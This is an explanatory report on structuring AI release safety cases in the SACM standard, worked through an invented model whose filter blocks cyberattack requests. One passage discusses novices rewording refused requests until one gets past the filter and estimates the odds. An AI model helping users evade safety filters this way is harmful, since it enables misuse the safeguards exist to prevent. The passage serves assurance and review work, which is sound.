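# Safety cases in the SACM format for AI release decisions

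## What a safety case is and why it might need a standard format

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. The nuclear, defence, aviation and railway industries have used safety cases for decades, and their regulators commonly review one before accepting a system. Interest has since spread to AI, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses the term for a structured argument that an AI system is "safe enough to deploy in a given way". The Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM) is a standard for storing such arguments as linked data that software can read. The Object Management Group (OMG), a not-for-profit consortium that writes specifications for the computer industry, maintains it.

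A safety case applies only to a given use in a given setting, so a case for driving a truck on paved roads does not cover rough ground. Setting matters similarly for AI. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) uses an engineering definition under which a system is safety-critical if its failure could kill people or do significant property damage, and finds that frontier AI (the most capable models) fits that definition in some deployment contexts.

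Security engineers write arguments with the same structure and call them security cases. For example, a developer's argument that thieves cannot copy its model would be a security case. The term "assurance case" covers both safety and security cases, along with arguments for any other property that a system must have.

### Claim, argument and evidence

Suppose the committee of a village hall wants to let its upstairs room for a party of sixty. Its claim is that the room is safe for that party. Nobody can check a claim like that directly, so the committee breaks it into smaller ones: the floor will carry the guests, and everyone can get out if there is a fire. Its evidence for the floor is a surveyor's report from last spring that puts the safe load at ten tonnes. The argument is the reasoning that connects the report to the claim: sixty adults weigh about five tonnes, well under the limit,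 so the floor will hold.

A doubter could challenge the report as out of date. But even if the report and the arithmetic are both right, the conclusion could still be wrong, because sixty people jumping in time to music load a floor more heavily than sixty people standing on it. The main reason for writing the argument down is that a folder with only the report and the conclusion would leave out the step that fails.

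The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gives an AI example in *Annexe 5* of its guidance on explaining AI decisions. The claim is that a system is sufficiently robust. The argument is that the developers trained it on deliberately difficult inputs that imitate harsh real-world conditions, and the evidence is the record of that training. A sceptical reviewer would probably also want test results on new inputs, because the record proves that the training took place but not that it worked.

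In a real safety case, the smaller claims rest on still smaller ones, several levels down, and one claim may help support several others, so the claims form a network.

### How people draw the argument

Engineers first wrote safety cases in ordinary prose. *Model Based System Assurance Using the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (Wei, Kelly and colleagues, 2019) describes three problems with this: engineers do not always write clearly, cross-references interrupt the main argument, and readers of the same text can understand its argument differently.

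Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s, replaces the prose with a diagram. *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis* (2026) lists its elements as goals, strategies, contexts, justifications, assumptions and solutions. A goal is a claim, a strategy is the reasoning that breaks one goal into several, and a solution is a piece of evidence. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026) gives a small example whose top goal is "Control System is acceptably safe to operate". Two context boxes beside the goal cover the system's operating role and what counts as the control system. The diagram then splits the goal into sub-goals until each is small enough for evidence to support it directly.

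Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) serves the same purpose with fewer kinds of element. Its claims rest on arguments, which rest on evidence. Wei and colleagues think GSN breaks an argument down more finely than CAE does. They helped create GSN and were principal contributors to SACM, so they are well informed about the three but have a stake in how they compare.

Safety cases drawn as diagrams also have problems. Charles Haddon-Cave, who reviewed the 2006 crash of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft, complained about GSN charts that were several yards long and had become an end in themselves. He also warned that an argument with "the aircraft is safe" as its top goal tends to conclude that the aircraft is safe.

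### From a picture to linked data

An ordinary drawing program treats a GSN diagram as a set of shapes with words in them. It doesn't distinguish a claim from a piece of evidence, so an author can connect them the wrong way round. A metamodel fills this gap by specifying which kinds of element a model may contain and how they may connect.

SACM is a metamodel for assurance cases, which means it defines the kinds of things a case can contain and the rules for how they relate. A library catalogue also has a metamodel. It contains books, authors and copies, every copy belongs to exactly one book, and a book may have several authors. The entries for a particular library are the model, and software can reject an entry for a copy that belongs to no book. David Wheeler of the Linux Foundation quotes one of SACM's rules in an entry in OMG's *SACM 2.4 RTF — Open Issues*. The rule is that a link presenting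 something as evidence must start from a reference to an artifact, which is SACM's word for the record of a piece of evidence. Software can therefore catch an author who presents a bare claim as evidence.

The data also needs a file format. XML is a way of writing data as plain text, with a named tag around each item. XMI, short for XML Metadata Interchange, is OMG's set of rules for turning a model into XML and back again. Part of the village hall's case might look like this, with invented tags much simpler than the real ones:

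```
<claim id="C2">The floor will carry sixty guests</claim>
<artifact id="E1" date="2026-04-14">Surveyor's load report</artifact>
<evidenceLink from="E1" to="C2"/>
```

Only the third line has no equivalent in a prose report. It records which document the committee offers in support of which claim, in a form that a program can follow. OMG's *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM)* (2022) requires conforming tools to be able to import and export whole assurance cases as valid XMI, in files like this one.

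Once the argument is stored as data, software can check that a safety case is well formed. In GSN, for example, a strategy may not rest directly on a solution, and Wei and colleagues point out that a program can detect breaches of this rule. Software can also generate a readable report from the case or join cases that different teams have written. According to the University of York's *Isabelle/SACM* page, Isabelle/SACM also links claims to the results of formal verification, which are computer-checked mathematical proofs about a system.

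Tracing claims to their evidence may matter more for AI. SACM has a built-in way to link a description of evidence to the actual document. GSN and CAE describe evidence in words, and Wei and colleagues note that neither has a built-in way to make that link. If a developer retrains a model after testing it, a program could follow the SACM links from each old test result and list every claim that depended on it, whereas a person with a two-hundred-page report would have to read it to find those claims.

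OMG's main reason for a standard format is to let tools exchange safety cases, but the record on exchange is weaker. Wei and colleagues cite a survey that found 32 tools supporting GSN. Most did not store the argument as a model, and those that did tended to use their own metamodels, so a case written in one tool might not open properly in another. Several claimed to support SACM, but in 2019 this was a version that OMG had already replaced.

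SACM does not store the layout of a diagram. In 2020 Wheeler asked OMG to include the position and size of each box, because people arrange diagrams to make them easier to follow. OMG's *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel — Closed Issues* records that layout is outside the scope of the standard. If someone opens the file in a second tool, the argument will be the same, but the tool may draw it quite differently.

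The more serious limit is that, as OMG states, putting an argument into SACM does not imply that it is complete, valid or correct. The standard leaves evaluating and accepting the argument to others. The village hall's file would pass every format check even though it does not account for the jumping guests.

If one board reads a safety case once, careful prose is probably enough. A standard format becomes worthwhile when the developer revises the case with each new model and when readers with different tools need different amounts of it. The ICO expects such a range of readers. It suggests a plain summary for the people affected by a decision and a fuller version for experts and auditors, with commercially sensitive evidence in a repository that only some of them can open.

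### Versions of the standard

OMG's *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (2026) dates SACM version 1.0 to January 2013. That version put separate metamodels for arguments and evidence into a common container, with little change to either. The task force hoped to merge them properly in version 1.1 (June 2015), but found the job too large for a minor release and only tidied the terms and logic. Version 2.0 merged them in March 2018. Version 2.1 (April 2020) added a graphical notation, and version 2.2 (June 2021) explained how one package can show selected elements to another. Version 2.3 first appeared as a beta in September 2022, according to OMG's *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (2022), and became formal in October 2023. It added a profile that lets tools for UML, a widely used language for software diagrams, work with SACM, and it allowed categories of terms to contain other categories.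 A beta of version 2.4 followed in September 2026.

OMG offers the beta for information only and tells anyone who wants to comply to follow the formal version. From here on, this report therefore uses the SACM element names and rules from version 2.3 unless it names another version. The 2.2 document's explanations of the argument still apply, since none of the ten issues that OMG closed for 2.3 changed how arguments are structured. Version 2.4 looks like a bigger change. A marked-up draft from OMG's revision task force proposes weights for the strength of a link and support for several conflicting assessments of the same case.

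### The release decision and its other documents

An AI release decision determines who may use a model, in what form and under what conditions. *Safety cases for frontier AI* treats both releasing a system to certain users and applying it to certain real-world tasks as deployment. Release options range from publishing the model's weights (the numbers that make it work), which anyone can then copy, to offering access only through the developer's own servers.

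Recent releases have come in stages. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9, 2026, after a preview limited to "trusted partners" at the request of the US government. OpenAI also held back parts of the release of Astra, its next major model, for several weeks to build and test stronger protections, and planned to give the most advanced cybersecurity features only to vetted users at first, according to Rediff's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Launch Advanced AI; Astra Sparks Monitoring Concerns* (2026). Each stage needs its own claim, because an argument that vetted security teams will not misuse a feature does not support releasing it to everyone.

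The safety case covers the release candidate, which is the exact model version and the safeguards around it that the developer proposes to release. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) sketches a possible review process. A writer sends the case to a red team, a group whose job is to find faults. The red team returns it with objections or passes it to a decision-maker, who can also send it back. AISI thinks safety cases are likely to be most useful inside companies for now, though it can imagine developers sharing them with third parties or publishing them in some form.

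At present, developers mostly publish system cards. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development* describes these as reports, released with a model, that explain how the developer tested it, what its limits are and where it could cause problems. A system card can give the rate at which a model refuses dangerous requests without claiming that the rate is high enough for public release, whereas a safety case has to make and defend that claim. The distinction is not sharp, because system cards do contain some reasoning about deployment, but Samadi (2026), in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, observes that the evidence that matters most to the decision can stay inside the company.

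In a risk report, a developer describes the dangers its models pose and how serious it judges them to be. The reasoning may be as careful as in a safety case, but the report need not end with a claim about one release candidate and one group of users.

In an audit, someone other than the developer examines the developer's claims. A safety case is one of the things an auditor might examine, so it helps to ask exactly what the auditor looked at. *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation* proposes a method for auditing the public document, not the model, and warns that a document can be well structured even when its supporting evidence is inaccessible. The same could be true of a well-structured SACM file.

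As of October 2026, no AI developer appears to use SACM for its safety cases. OMG's list of contributors to the 2.4 beta includes MITRE, Carnegie Mellon University, Northrop Grumman and the University of York, but no AI laboratory. This is weak evidence, because a company could use the standard privately without helping to write it. Still, the laboratories seem to be at an earlier stage. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 28, 2026) calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says the company is still working on a framework for them. Its guidelines concern whether to continue a training run, not whether to release the resulting model.

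## The argument package and its parts

The example here is invented. A developer wants to release a model, M, through an API, which lets customers' software send requests to a model running on the developer's own servers. The developer has surrounded M with safeguards, S, that detect and block requests for help with cyberattacks. Its safety case makes four claims:

- C1: M, released through an API with safeguards S, gives novices no material help with serious cyberattacks.
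- C2: S blocks at least 98% of the harmful requests in test set R.
- C3: The developer fixes new bypasses (ways of getting round S) within 72 hours.
- C4: R represents what novices would ask.

The release depends on C1, which the other three claims are meant to support. The developer assumes C4 without evidence.

Three documents provide evidence about these claims. E1 is the developer's own test report, in which S blocked 988 of the 1,000 requests in R, or 98.8%. E2 is the log of a drill in which engineers had to close bypasses that their colleagues had found. E3 comes from an outside tester, who read the same 1,000 responses and judged that 31 of the 988 "blocked" ones still gave the user something useful. That leaves 957 blocked requests, or 95.7%, which is below the figure in C2.

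### The two packages

The assurance case package contains the whole case. Inside it, the argument package holds the reasoning, the artifact package holds records of the evidence, and the terminology package holds definitions. M's argument package contains the four claims, the links between them, and pointers to the three documents. The version and date of E1 belong in the artifact package, and the meaning of "blocked" belongs in the terminology package.

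The difference matters when the developer sends the case to someone else. OMG has a conformance level for tools that exchange only argument packages, and it does not require support for evidence records or definitions. A reviewer who received only M's argument package could follow the reasoning from C2 to C1, but could not look up which version of S the developer had tested or see the developer's definition of "blocked", which the outside tester disputes.

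One assurance case can contain several argument packages. The team that builds S might keep the full argument for C2 in its own package, while the release team keeps the argument for C1 in another. SACM joins the two packages with a binding, a package that can also contain an argument for why they fit together. Robert Martin of MITRE, who filed most of the change requests for version 2.4, considers the package structures in 2.3 too loose. The draft for 2.4 has stricter rules on which packages can contain which others.

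### Claims, references and explanations

OMG's *SACM Argumentation Metamodel*, the standard's chapter on arguments, defines a claim as a statement that can be true or false but not both. "Test S again" is an instruction, so it can't be a claim. C1 is a claim, although nobody can decide whether it is true until the developer explains how much help counts as "material".

An ArtifactReference points from the argument to a piece of evidence or another document. E1, E2 and E3 are ArtifactReferences. The type of link determines whether a document serves as evidence, context or extra description. A reference can point to several records or to none, so an author can add one before the cited report exists.

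ArgumentReasoning is a written explanation of why a step in the argument works. For M, the developer might write, "If S stops almost every harmful request and engineers soon close any gap, novices will get too little help to matter." This explanation, AR1, is roughly equivalent to a strategy in GSN. OMG intends ArgumentReasoning for steps that are not obvious, and it can refer to a separate argument package if a short note isn't enough.

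### What each link can connect

A link in SACM is an asserted relationship. Each link has exactly one target but can have several sources. These are the three main types, as Wheeler reads the 2.3 text in OMG's *SACM 2.4 RTF*:

| Link | What the author declares | Allowed source | Allowed target |
|---|---|---|---|
| AssertedInference | If the source is true, so is the target | Claim or another link | Claim or another link |
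| AssertedEvidence | The source helps to establish that the target is true | ArtifactReference | Claim or another link |
| AssertedContext | The source sets the scope of the target or a condition for it | ArtifactReference or claim | Claim, another link or ArgumentReasoning |

In SACM diagrams, OMG draws the arrow from the supporting element to the element it supports. GSN's arrows run the other way, from a goal down to its support, so anyone converting a GSN diagram has to reverse them.

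C2 and C3 support C1 together. Blocking 98% of requests would not protect anyone for long if bypasses stayed open, and fixing bypasses quickly would achieve little if S let most requests through. The developer therefore makes C2 and C3 the two sources of one inference. Two separate inferences would imply that either claim alone is enough to establish C1. However, the SACM 2.3 definition of an inference does not state whether all of its sources must be true or only one. The drafts for 2.4 add explicit joins, including "and" and "or", to specify this.

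One AssertedEvidence link connects E1 to C2, and another connects E2 to C3. The same report may support several claims, but each claim needs its own link because a link can have only one target.

AssertedContext can supply information needed to understand a claim, or it can record a precondition. A document listing the filters in S would be context for C1, because without it a reader wouldn't know what C1 covers. A claim can be context when it states a precondition. C2 is about a test set and C1 is about real people, so the inference from C2 to C1 holds only if the test set resembles what those people would ask. The developer can record this condition by making C4 context for the inference itself. Making C4 a third source alongside C2 and C3 would leave the argument much the same, but the diagram would no longer show that C4 is a condition on the inference.

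Two other link types connect one ArtifactReference to another, one for support and one for context. For example, a record of how the developer trained its graders could support E1. OMG warns that support between documents can be ambiguous, because a reader may not know which statement in one supports which statement in the other. In that case, it recommends writing out the statements as claims and connecting them with an inference.

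### The example as data

The table below shows the whole example. L1 to L5 are the links, and K1 is a claim about how much confidence to place in E1.

| Element | SACM type | Content or connection | Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Claim | M, released through an API with S, gives novices no material help with serious cyberattacks | asserted |
| C2 | Claim | S blocks at least 98% of the harmful requests in R | asserted |
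| C3 | Claim | The developer fixes new bypasses within 72 hours | asserted |
| C4 | Claim | R represents what novices would ask | assumed |
| K1 | Claim | E1 gives only moderate confidence in C2, because the developer's own staff graded the responses | asserted |
| AR1 | ArgumentReasoning | Why C2 and C3 together lead to C1 | none |
| E1 | ArtifactReference | Test report: 988 of 1,000 blocked | none |
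| E2 | ArtifactReference | Response-drill log | none |
| E3 | ArtifactReference | Outside tester's report: 957 of 1,000 blocked | none |
| L1 | AssertedInference | From C2 and C3 to C1 | asserted |
| L2 | AssertedEvidence | From E1 to C2 | asserted |
| L3 | AssertedEvidence | From E2 to C3 | asserted |
| L4 | AssertedEvidence, counter | From E3 to C2 | asserted |
| L5 | AssertedContext | From C4 to L1 | asserted |

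Part of the file might look like this. The tags are simplified, but the names of the attributes come from version 2.3.

```
<claim id="C2">S blocks at least 98% of the harmful requests in R</claim>
<claim id="C4" assertionDeclaration="assumed">R represents what novices would ask</claim>
<assertedInference id="L1" source="C2 C3" target="C1" reasoning="AR1"/>
<assertedEvidence id="L2" source="E1" target="C2" metaClaim="K1"/>
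<assertedEvidence id="L4" source="E3" target="C2" isCounter="true"/>
<assertedContext id="L5" source="C4" target="L1"/>
```

C2 has no declaration in this fragment because "asserted" is the default. Similarly, a link counts in favour of its target unless the author sets isCounter to true.

### Why links are assertions

An assertion in SACM is anything the author puts forward as true. Claims and links are both assertions. When the developer draws L1, it also asserts that C1 follows from C2 and C3. That could be false even if C1, C2 and C3 were all true.

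ArtifactReferences and ArgumentReasoning are not assertions. Whether a test report exists is a matter of fact, and a reviewer judges whether it supports the claim that the developer has attached to it. In version 2.3, a reviewer therefore can't label E1 as defeated and would have to apply that label to L2, the link from E1 to C2.

This lets a critic challenge M's safety case at several points. Someone who thinks the 98% figure is wrong should challenge C2, as the outside tester does. Someone who finds that the developer ran the test on an older version of S should challenge L2, because C2 might still be true of the current version, but E1 would no longer be good evidence for it.

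An attack on L1 could do more damage. Suppose a novice rewords each request that S refuses and tries again. If every attempt had an independent 1.2% chance of getting through, the chance of at least one success in fifty attempts would be 1 − 0.988^50, or about 45%. Real attempts would not be independent, so the true figure could be much higher or lower. The novice could make all fifty attempts in an afternoon, well within the 72 hours C3 allows for a fix, so C1 could be false even if C2 and C3 were both true.

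A reviewer can record this objection by adding a claim that novices can reword refused requests until one gets through, and connecting it to L1 with a counter link. If links were only lines on a diagram, the reviewer would have to attach the objection to C2 or C3, even though neither is wrong.

### Objections and confidence

The isCounter flag reverses the purpose of a link. On AssertedEvidence it marks counter-evidence, such as E3, and on AssertedInference it marks a counter-argument. The flag records that someone has raised an objection, but not whether it succeeded. The author records the result separately by changing the declaration of the challenged claim or link.

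The developer has three reasonable ways to respond to E3. It could accept the outside tester's count and mark C2 as defeated. If it thinks the tester's grading was wrong, it could mark L4 as defeated and attach its reasons. It could also leave the disagreement open and mark C2 as needing more support. The 2.3 definitions contain no rule for updating C1 when an author marks C2 as defeated, so a file could show a defeated C2 beneath a C1 that still looks sound. Reviewers need to check for this mismatch themselves or use a tool that detects it.

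*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0* (2024) argues for keeping doubts in the case even after they are resolved, so that later developers and assessors can see what people questioned and how the author replied. On this view, C2 stays in the case after the developer has given up on it, as does an objection that the developer has answered. The 2024 report calls a recorded doubt a defeater. An author can develop a defeater into its own argument, which either confirms or refutes the doubt. Some people build a whole case this way, trying to refute every reason why the top claim could be false.

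A reviewer might accept that E1 supports C2 but trust E1 less than an independent test. SACM records this confidence separately with metaClaim, a reference from an assertion to a claim about that assertion. L2 refers to K1, the claim that confidence in L2 is only moderate because the developer's own staff graded the responses. K1 is an ordinary claim, so it can be supported with evidence and disputed. Unlike an objection such as E3, K1 does not count against C2, and it would be worth recording even if C2 were true.

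### The six declarations

Every claim and every link has exactly one assertion declaration. Version 2.3 offers six:

- *asserted*: the author puts the statement forward, and readers can expect support for it.
- *needsSupport*: the statement still needs further evidence or argument.
- *assumed*: the author takes the statement to be true without supporting it.
- *axiomatic*: the author declares the statement true in a way that needs no support.
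- *defeated*: counter-evidence or a counter-argument has overturned the statement.
- *asCited*: the statement stands for one held elsewhere and takes its declaration from the original.

Asserted and needsSupport can be hard to tell apart, because OMG allows an asserted claim to be part of an unfinished argument. Suppose E2 covers only two bypasses, which engineers fixed in 40 and 61 hours. Nothing contradicts C3, but two cases are weak evidence for a promise about every future bypass. If the developer is willing to defend C3 on those two cases, it should leave the claim as asserted. If it agrees that it should run more drills first, C3 is needsSupport, even though it already has some evidence.

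C4 has no evidence, so it could be either needsSupport or assumed. It is needsSupport if the developer intends to collect real questions from novices and compare them with R before the release, and assumed if the developer intends to release M without checking. The difference matters to whoever approves the release, because needsSupport marks unfinished work, while assumed marks a risk that the developer is asking them to accept.

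An assumption can seem obvious without being axiomatic. For example, the claim that novices can reach M only through the API is not axiomatic, because even though the developer has not published the model's weights, a thief could copy them and post them online. The developer should support that claim with evidence about its security or admit that it is assumed. An example of an axiomatic claim is that 988 is more than 98% of 1,000.

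If the developer checks the 31 disputed responses and can't tell who is right, C2 needs more support. If it agrees with the tester, C2 is defeated, because 95.7% is less than 98%. The same result would support the weaker claim that S blocks at least 95% of the requests, but the developer would then have to reconsider whether that is enough for C1.

A claim marked asCited takes its status from the claim it cites. Suppose the security team keeps the full argument for C3 in its own package, and the release case contains a claim that cites C3. If the security team later marks C3 as defeated, an asCited claim in the release case becomes defeated too, whereas one marked asserted keeps that label. Similarly, if the security team only assumed C3, the asCited claim is also only assumed.

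The same labels apply to links, and OMG's *Concrete Syntax (Graphical Notations) for the Argumentation Metamodel* gives each label its own style of arrow. Marking L1 as assumed would mean that the developer takes the step to C1 for granted. If the developer marked L2 as defeated, C2 would lose the support of E1 but might still be true.

### What version 2.4 would change

The six declarations record different kinds of information. Asserted, assumed and axiomatic describe the author's basis for stating a claim, defeated describes the result of a challenge, and needsSupport indicates that work remains. Because a claim can have only one declaration, recording one kind of information can erase another. If the developer assumed C4 and later found it to be false, they would have to replace assumed with defeated, and the file would no longer show that C4 had been an assumption.

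Martin raised this problem in a change request, arguing that "defeated" and "asCited" are independent ideas that don't belong in the list. OMG's draft annex, *Transformation from SACM 2.3 to SACM 2.4*, keeps only "asserted", "assumed" and "axiomatic". "Defeated" becomes a separate property that can apply to anything in the argument, including an ArtifactReference, so C4 could be both assumed and defeated. "Needs development" becomes a property that can apply to any element in the case, so an author could use it to flag an unfinished definition or evidence record.

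These details come from the revision task force's drafts, and the wording of the September beta may differ. OMG's *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel 2.4 RTF Agenda* (2026) scheduled a review of changes from five ballots for June 4, three months before the beta. After that meeting, OMG's list of open issues still included the change to the declarations.

The drafts also change how citation works. An element can refer to its original directly, or by a web-style identifier if the original is in another model, so it no longer needs a declaration to mark it as cited. The draft notation still has a symbol for an asCited claim. According to OMG, an optional part of the draft lets authors add their own declarations, each defined by a rule.

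The draft annex describes the conversion from 2.3 to 2.4 as fairly straightforward, and for M's safety case most of it would be. But if C4 were marked as defeated, a converter could not recover whether the developer had originally asserted or assumed it, so someone would have to remember or check an older copy.

In a marked-up draft of OMG's *SACM Argumentation Metamodel*, the new "defeated" property can be true, false or empty, where empty means that nobody has decided yet. The default is false, so if a tool filled in the default for C2, the file would record that C2 had survived the challenge from E3 before anyone had judged whether it had. To prevent this, the developer would have to leave the value empty on purpose.

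The same draft gives isCounter a stricter meaning. An ordinary evidence link means that the evidence "undefeats" the claim, and a counter link means that the evidence defeats it. In M's case, L2 would undefeat C2 while L4 defeated it. Under 2.3 the developer can leave the conflict between E1 and E3 unresolved, but under the draft reading the two links can't both hold. The developer would probably have to mark one of them as defeated, and so take a position on the 31 responses. That would make the file more consistent, but it might push authors to settle a dispute before they have the evidence to do so.

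The draft optionally supports conflicting assessments, which would help with disputes like this one. The outside tester could mark C2 as defeated in one assessment, and the developer could leave it undefeated in another. Each judgement would be labelled as based on the assessor's opinion (the default), the logic of the argument or a stated rule. An assessor could also record a gap, meaning something the case should contain but doesn't.

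The draft also restricts context to ArtifactReferences, so C4 in the example could no longer be the direct source of L5. The developer would have to make C4 a premise of L1 or point to it through an ArtifactReference, which in the draft can refer to any element.

The draft would also let a claim point to its own subject, replacing metaClaim. K1 would point to L2, whereas in SACM 2.3, L2 has to point to K1. Outside reviewers could then add a claim about a link without editing the link. They could also add a claim about E1, which metaClaim does not allow because E1 is not an assertion.

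### The gap between ArgumentReasoning and inferences

In February 2026 Wheeler reported that version 2.3 does not properly specify how an explanation such as AR1 connects to an inference such as L1. In the standard's diagrams, a link is a dot with plain lines from its sources and an arrow to its target. An author who wants to show that AR1 explains L1 will naturally draw a plain line from AR1 to the dot, but version 2.3 does not define what that line means.

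It could mean either of two things. Every link has an optional field called "reasoning", which can hold one explanation, and AR1 seems to belong there. But the notation has no symbol for that field. A plain line normally marks a source, so the drawing appears to make AR1 a premise. The text on inferences seems to rule that out, because it describes the sources as assertions and ArgumentReasoning is not an assertion. Two tools could therefore save the same drawing in different ways:

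```
<assertedInference id="L1" source="C2 C3" target="C1" reasoning="AR1"/>
<assertedInference id="L1" source="C2 C3 AR1" target="C1"/>
```

C1 rests on two premises in the top line, where AR1 is a note on the step, and on three premises in the bottom line.

If the developer's tool writes the bottom version and a reviewer's tool is built to read the top one, the reviewer's tool might reject the file, drop AR1 or display it as something that C1 depends on. If the file contained the top version, a tool that displayed only what the notation covers would leave AR1 off the diagram, and the reviewer would see no explanation for the most doubtful step in the case. Wheeler bases his argument on the text of the standard and does not report testing any tools, so it is unclear how often this happens in practice.

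There is some evidence for each reading. The "reasoning" field would have little purpose if explanations were meant to be sources. But Wheeler found that OMG's 2022 machine-readable profile accepts ArgumentReasoning as a source. The profile predates the final version of 2.3 and contains none of the standard's formal restrictions on sources. It would even accept a claim as the source of an evidence link, which the written standard forbids.

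Wheeler prefers to change the text so that ArgumentReasoning can be a source of an inference. This would match the profile and require no change to the notation. But it would leave authors with two places to put an explanation, and he warns that inconsistent choices could harm exchange between tools. He suggests treating a source as a visible part of the argument and the "reasoning" field as a hidden annotation, but he is not sure that this is the right distinction.

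Wheeler's other plausible solution is to declare that a plain line from an explanation always means the "reasoning" field, perhaps with a dashed line for clarity. This looks like the better choice for safety cases because it keeps premises, which have to be true, separate from comments on them. He also considers making ArgumentReasoning a kind of assertion, but thinks this would probably disrupt the standard too much, since labels such as "defeated" may not suit a description.

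OMG has not settled the question in the formal version. Until it does, the developer can put AR1 in the "reasoning" field and tell recipients. If C1 depends on something in AR1, such as the idea that a small amount of help doesn't matter, the developer should write that part as a claim. Reviewers could then ask for evidence for it or mark it as defeated, which version 2.3 does not let them do with ArgumentReasoning.

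## Evidence and defined terms inside the case

In M's argument package, E1 is only a pointer to the artifact package, where the developer identifies the report and records who wrote it, what they tested and how. OMG calls this history the provenance of the evidence and considers it relevant to cases that must provide a higher degree of assurance.

### The record of a test

An Artifact can record a plan or a diagram as well as a report. Six other classes describe its origin, properties and later history. The table gives fictional details for each class for E1. A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights at one point in training.

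| Class | What it records | Entry for E1 |
|---|---|---|
| Artifact | A piece of data, with its version and date | A1: test report, version 1.1, 7 August 2026 |
| Artifact | | A2: release candidate 2 (the checkpoint of 30 July, with S) |
| Artifact | | A3: M's 1,000 responses, 4 August 2026 |
| Activity | A piece of work, with its start and end | Blocking test, 3 to 4 August 2026 |
| Technique | The method | One attempt per request; staff grade each response |
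| Participant | A person, an organisation or a tool | The developer's evaluation team; harness H, build 31 |
| Resource | Where the file is | evals/blocking/report.pdf |
| Property | A characteristic of the artifact | 988 of 1,000 requests blocked |
| Event | A dated change in the artifact's life | Issued 7 August; corrected 12 August |

The harness, the software that sends the requests and collects the responses, can change the result. If H gave up on slow responses after thirty seconds and counted each empty one as blocked, S would look better than it is. OMG lists tools among the possible participants, but the Participant class has no version field, so the developer has to put the build number in the name or attach it as a Property.

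A1's version is 1.1 because the developer has corrected the report once. This number is unrelated to the version of M, so the tested candidate needs its own record, A2. Without A2, a reader would know which edition of the report they had but not which model it covered. An Artifact's version and date are both optional, so a record with neither would still be valid SACM.

Contributors to SACM have disagreed about whether a safety case should hold version information. Companies usually keep it in a configuration management system, which tracks every version of every part of a product. Luke Emmet (2011), in *Page73 ,section 13.2, figure21*, argued that SACM overlapped with configuration management and should leave the shared concepts to that field's standards. Samuel Redwine, in *Scope of availability of change management information*, argued that anything in a case can change, and that the history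 must be exchangeable along with the case even if the original is kept in another system. OMG kept the version field for artifacts because it wanted the case to describe its evidence completely and correctly. Redwine's argument seems stronger for AI releases, since an outside reviewer is unlikely to have a login for the developer's systems.

The entries in the table are no use until the developer connects them. SACM has one class for this, ArtifactAssetRelationship, which can join any of the entries to any others. In simplified form, part of E1's record would be:

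```
<relationship name="testedOn" source="BlockingTest" target="A2"/>
<relationship name="produced" source="BlockingTest" target="A3"/>
<relationship name="derivedFrom" source="A1" target="A3"/>
```

The developer chooses the names of relationships. Another company might write "ranAgainst" where this one writes "testedOn", so a program that looked for tests on old candidates by searching both companies' cases for "testedOn" would miss the other company's tests. OMG suggests keeping common relationships in a terminology package so that authors can reuse them, but it doesn't supply a list.

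The name of the class differs between the specification's text and its diagram. The definitions here come from the 2.2 text. Martin (2022) records in *List of companies, copyright dates, and description of changes needed* that OMG updated the artifact diagram for 2.3 because it had switched modelling tools. Martin later reported in OMG's list of open issues that the 2.3 diagram has "ArtifactAssertedRelationship" where the text has "ArtifactAssetRelationship". Wheeler found the diagram's version of the name in the 2022 machine-readable profile too, with the "target" field misspelt as "targt". A tool built from the profile and one built from the text could therefore fail to read each other's evidence records.

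### The file, the record and the claim

People often use "the evidence" for three things that can go wrong separately: the PDF on the developer's server, the record A1 that describes the PDF, and the developer's assertion, in link L2, that the PDF helps to establish C2.

If an engineer saves a new report over the old one at the same address, A1 describes a document that no longer exists, even though nobody has edited the safety case. A hash, a short code computed from a file's contents, would reveal the change. If someone enters "release candidate 3" in A2 by mistake, the record is wrong even though the report is accurate. Even when the report and the record are both accurate, L2 can still fail, for instance because R contains only requests in English and customers write in forty languages.

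Software can check that the record is well formed and perhaps that the address still works. Someone has to open the report to see whether it matches the record, and judging L2 takes knowledge of the subject.

SACM's designers had trouble separating the properties of a record from those of the artifact it represents. Redwine (2011) pointed out in *Properties of Model Elements must be Distinguished from Properties of what they Represent* that SACM models contain both kinds. For example, record A1 might date from 20 August, when someone entered it, while the report it represents dates from 7 August. OMG addressed this in version 2.0 with the Property class, which describes the artifact rather than the record.

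In *Properties as Assertions* (2011), Redwine asked whether a Property should count as an assertion, since whoever fills it in is asserting that the value is correct. The task force for version 1.1 agreed that the standard should distinguish more clearly between "uncontestable" properties and assertions, but deferred the work. OMG later closed both requests without a specific change and kept a simple model of properties. In version 2.2, some properties are objective, such as whether a test passed, and others depend on a person's judgement, such as the quality of a report.

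The Property "988 of 1,000 requests blocked" is open to dispute, because the outside tester counted 957. But since a Property is not an assertion, nobody can mark it as defeated or attach a counter link to it. The developer would do better to use Properties for facts that no one is likely to dispute, such as the number of requests, and to put the 988 figure in a claim.

### Evidence from an earlier release candidate

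The blocking test used release candidate 2. Since then the developer has trained M for another two weeks to improve its programming, and now proposes to release candidate 3. S is the same. E1 is still a good report on candidate 2, but the developer will not release that model.

C2 hides the problem, because it doesn't mention a candidate. The developer should first reword it so that it is about candidate 3, then add two claims that show how E1 bears on it:

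```
<claim id="C2">With candidate 3, S blocks at least 98% of the harmful requests in R</claim>
<claim id="C5">With candidate 2, S blocked 988 of the 1,000 requests in R</claim>
<claim id="C6" assertionDeclaration="needsSupport">With candidate 3, S lets through at most 8 more requests in R than with candidate 2</claim>
<assertedInference id="L6" source="C5 C6" target="C2"/>
```

Claim C6 allows evidence from one version to be used for the next. The number 8 is the margin in the old result, because C2 needs 980 blocked requests and candidate 2 had 988. L2 now runs from E1 to C5, which E1 does support, at least on the developer's grading.

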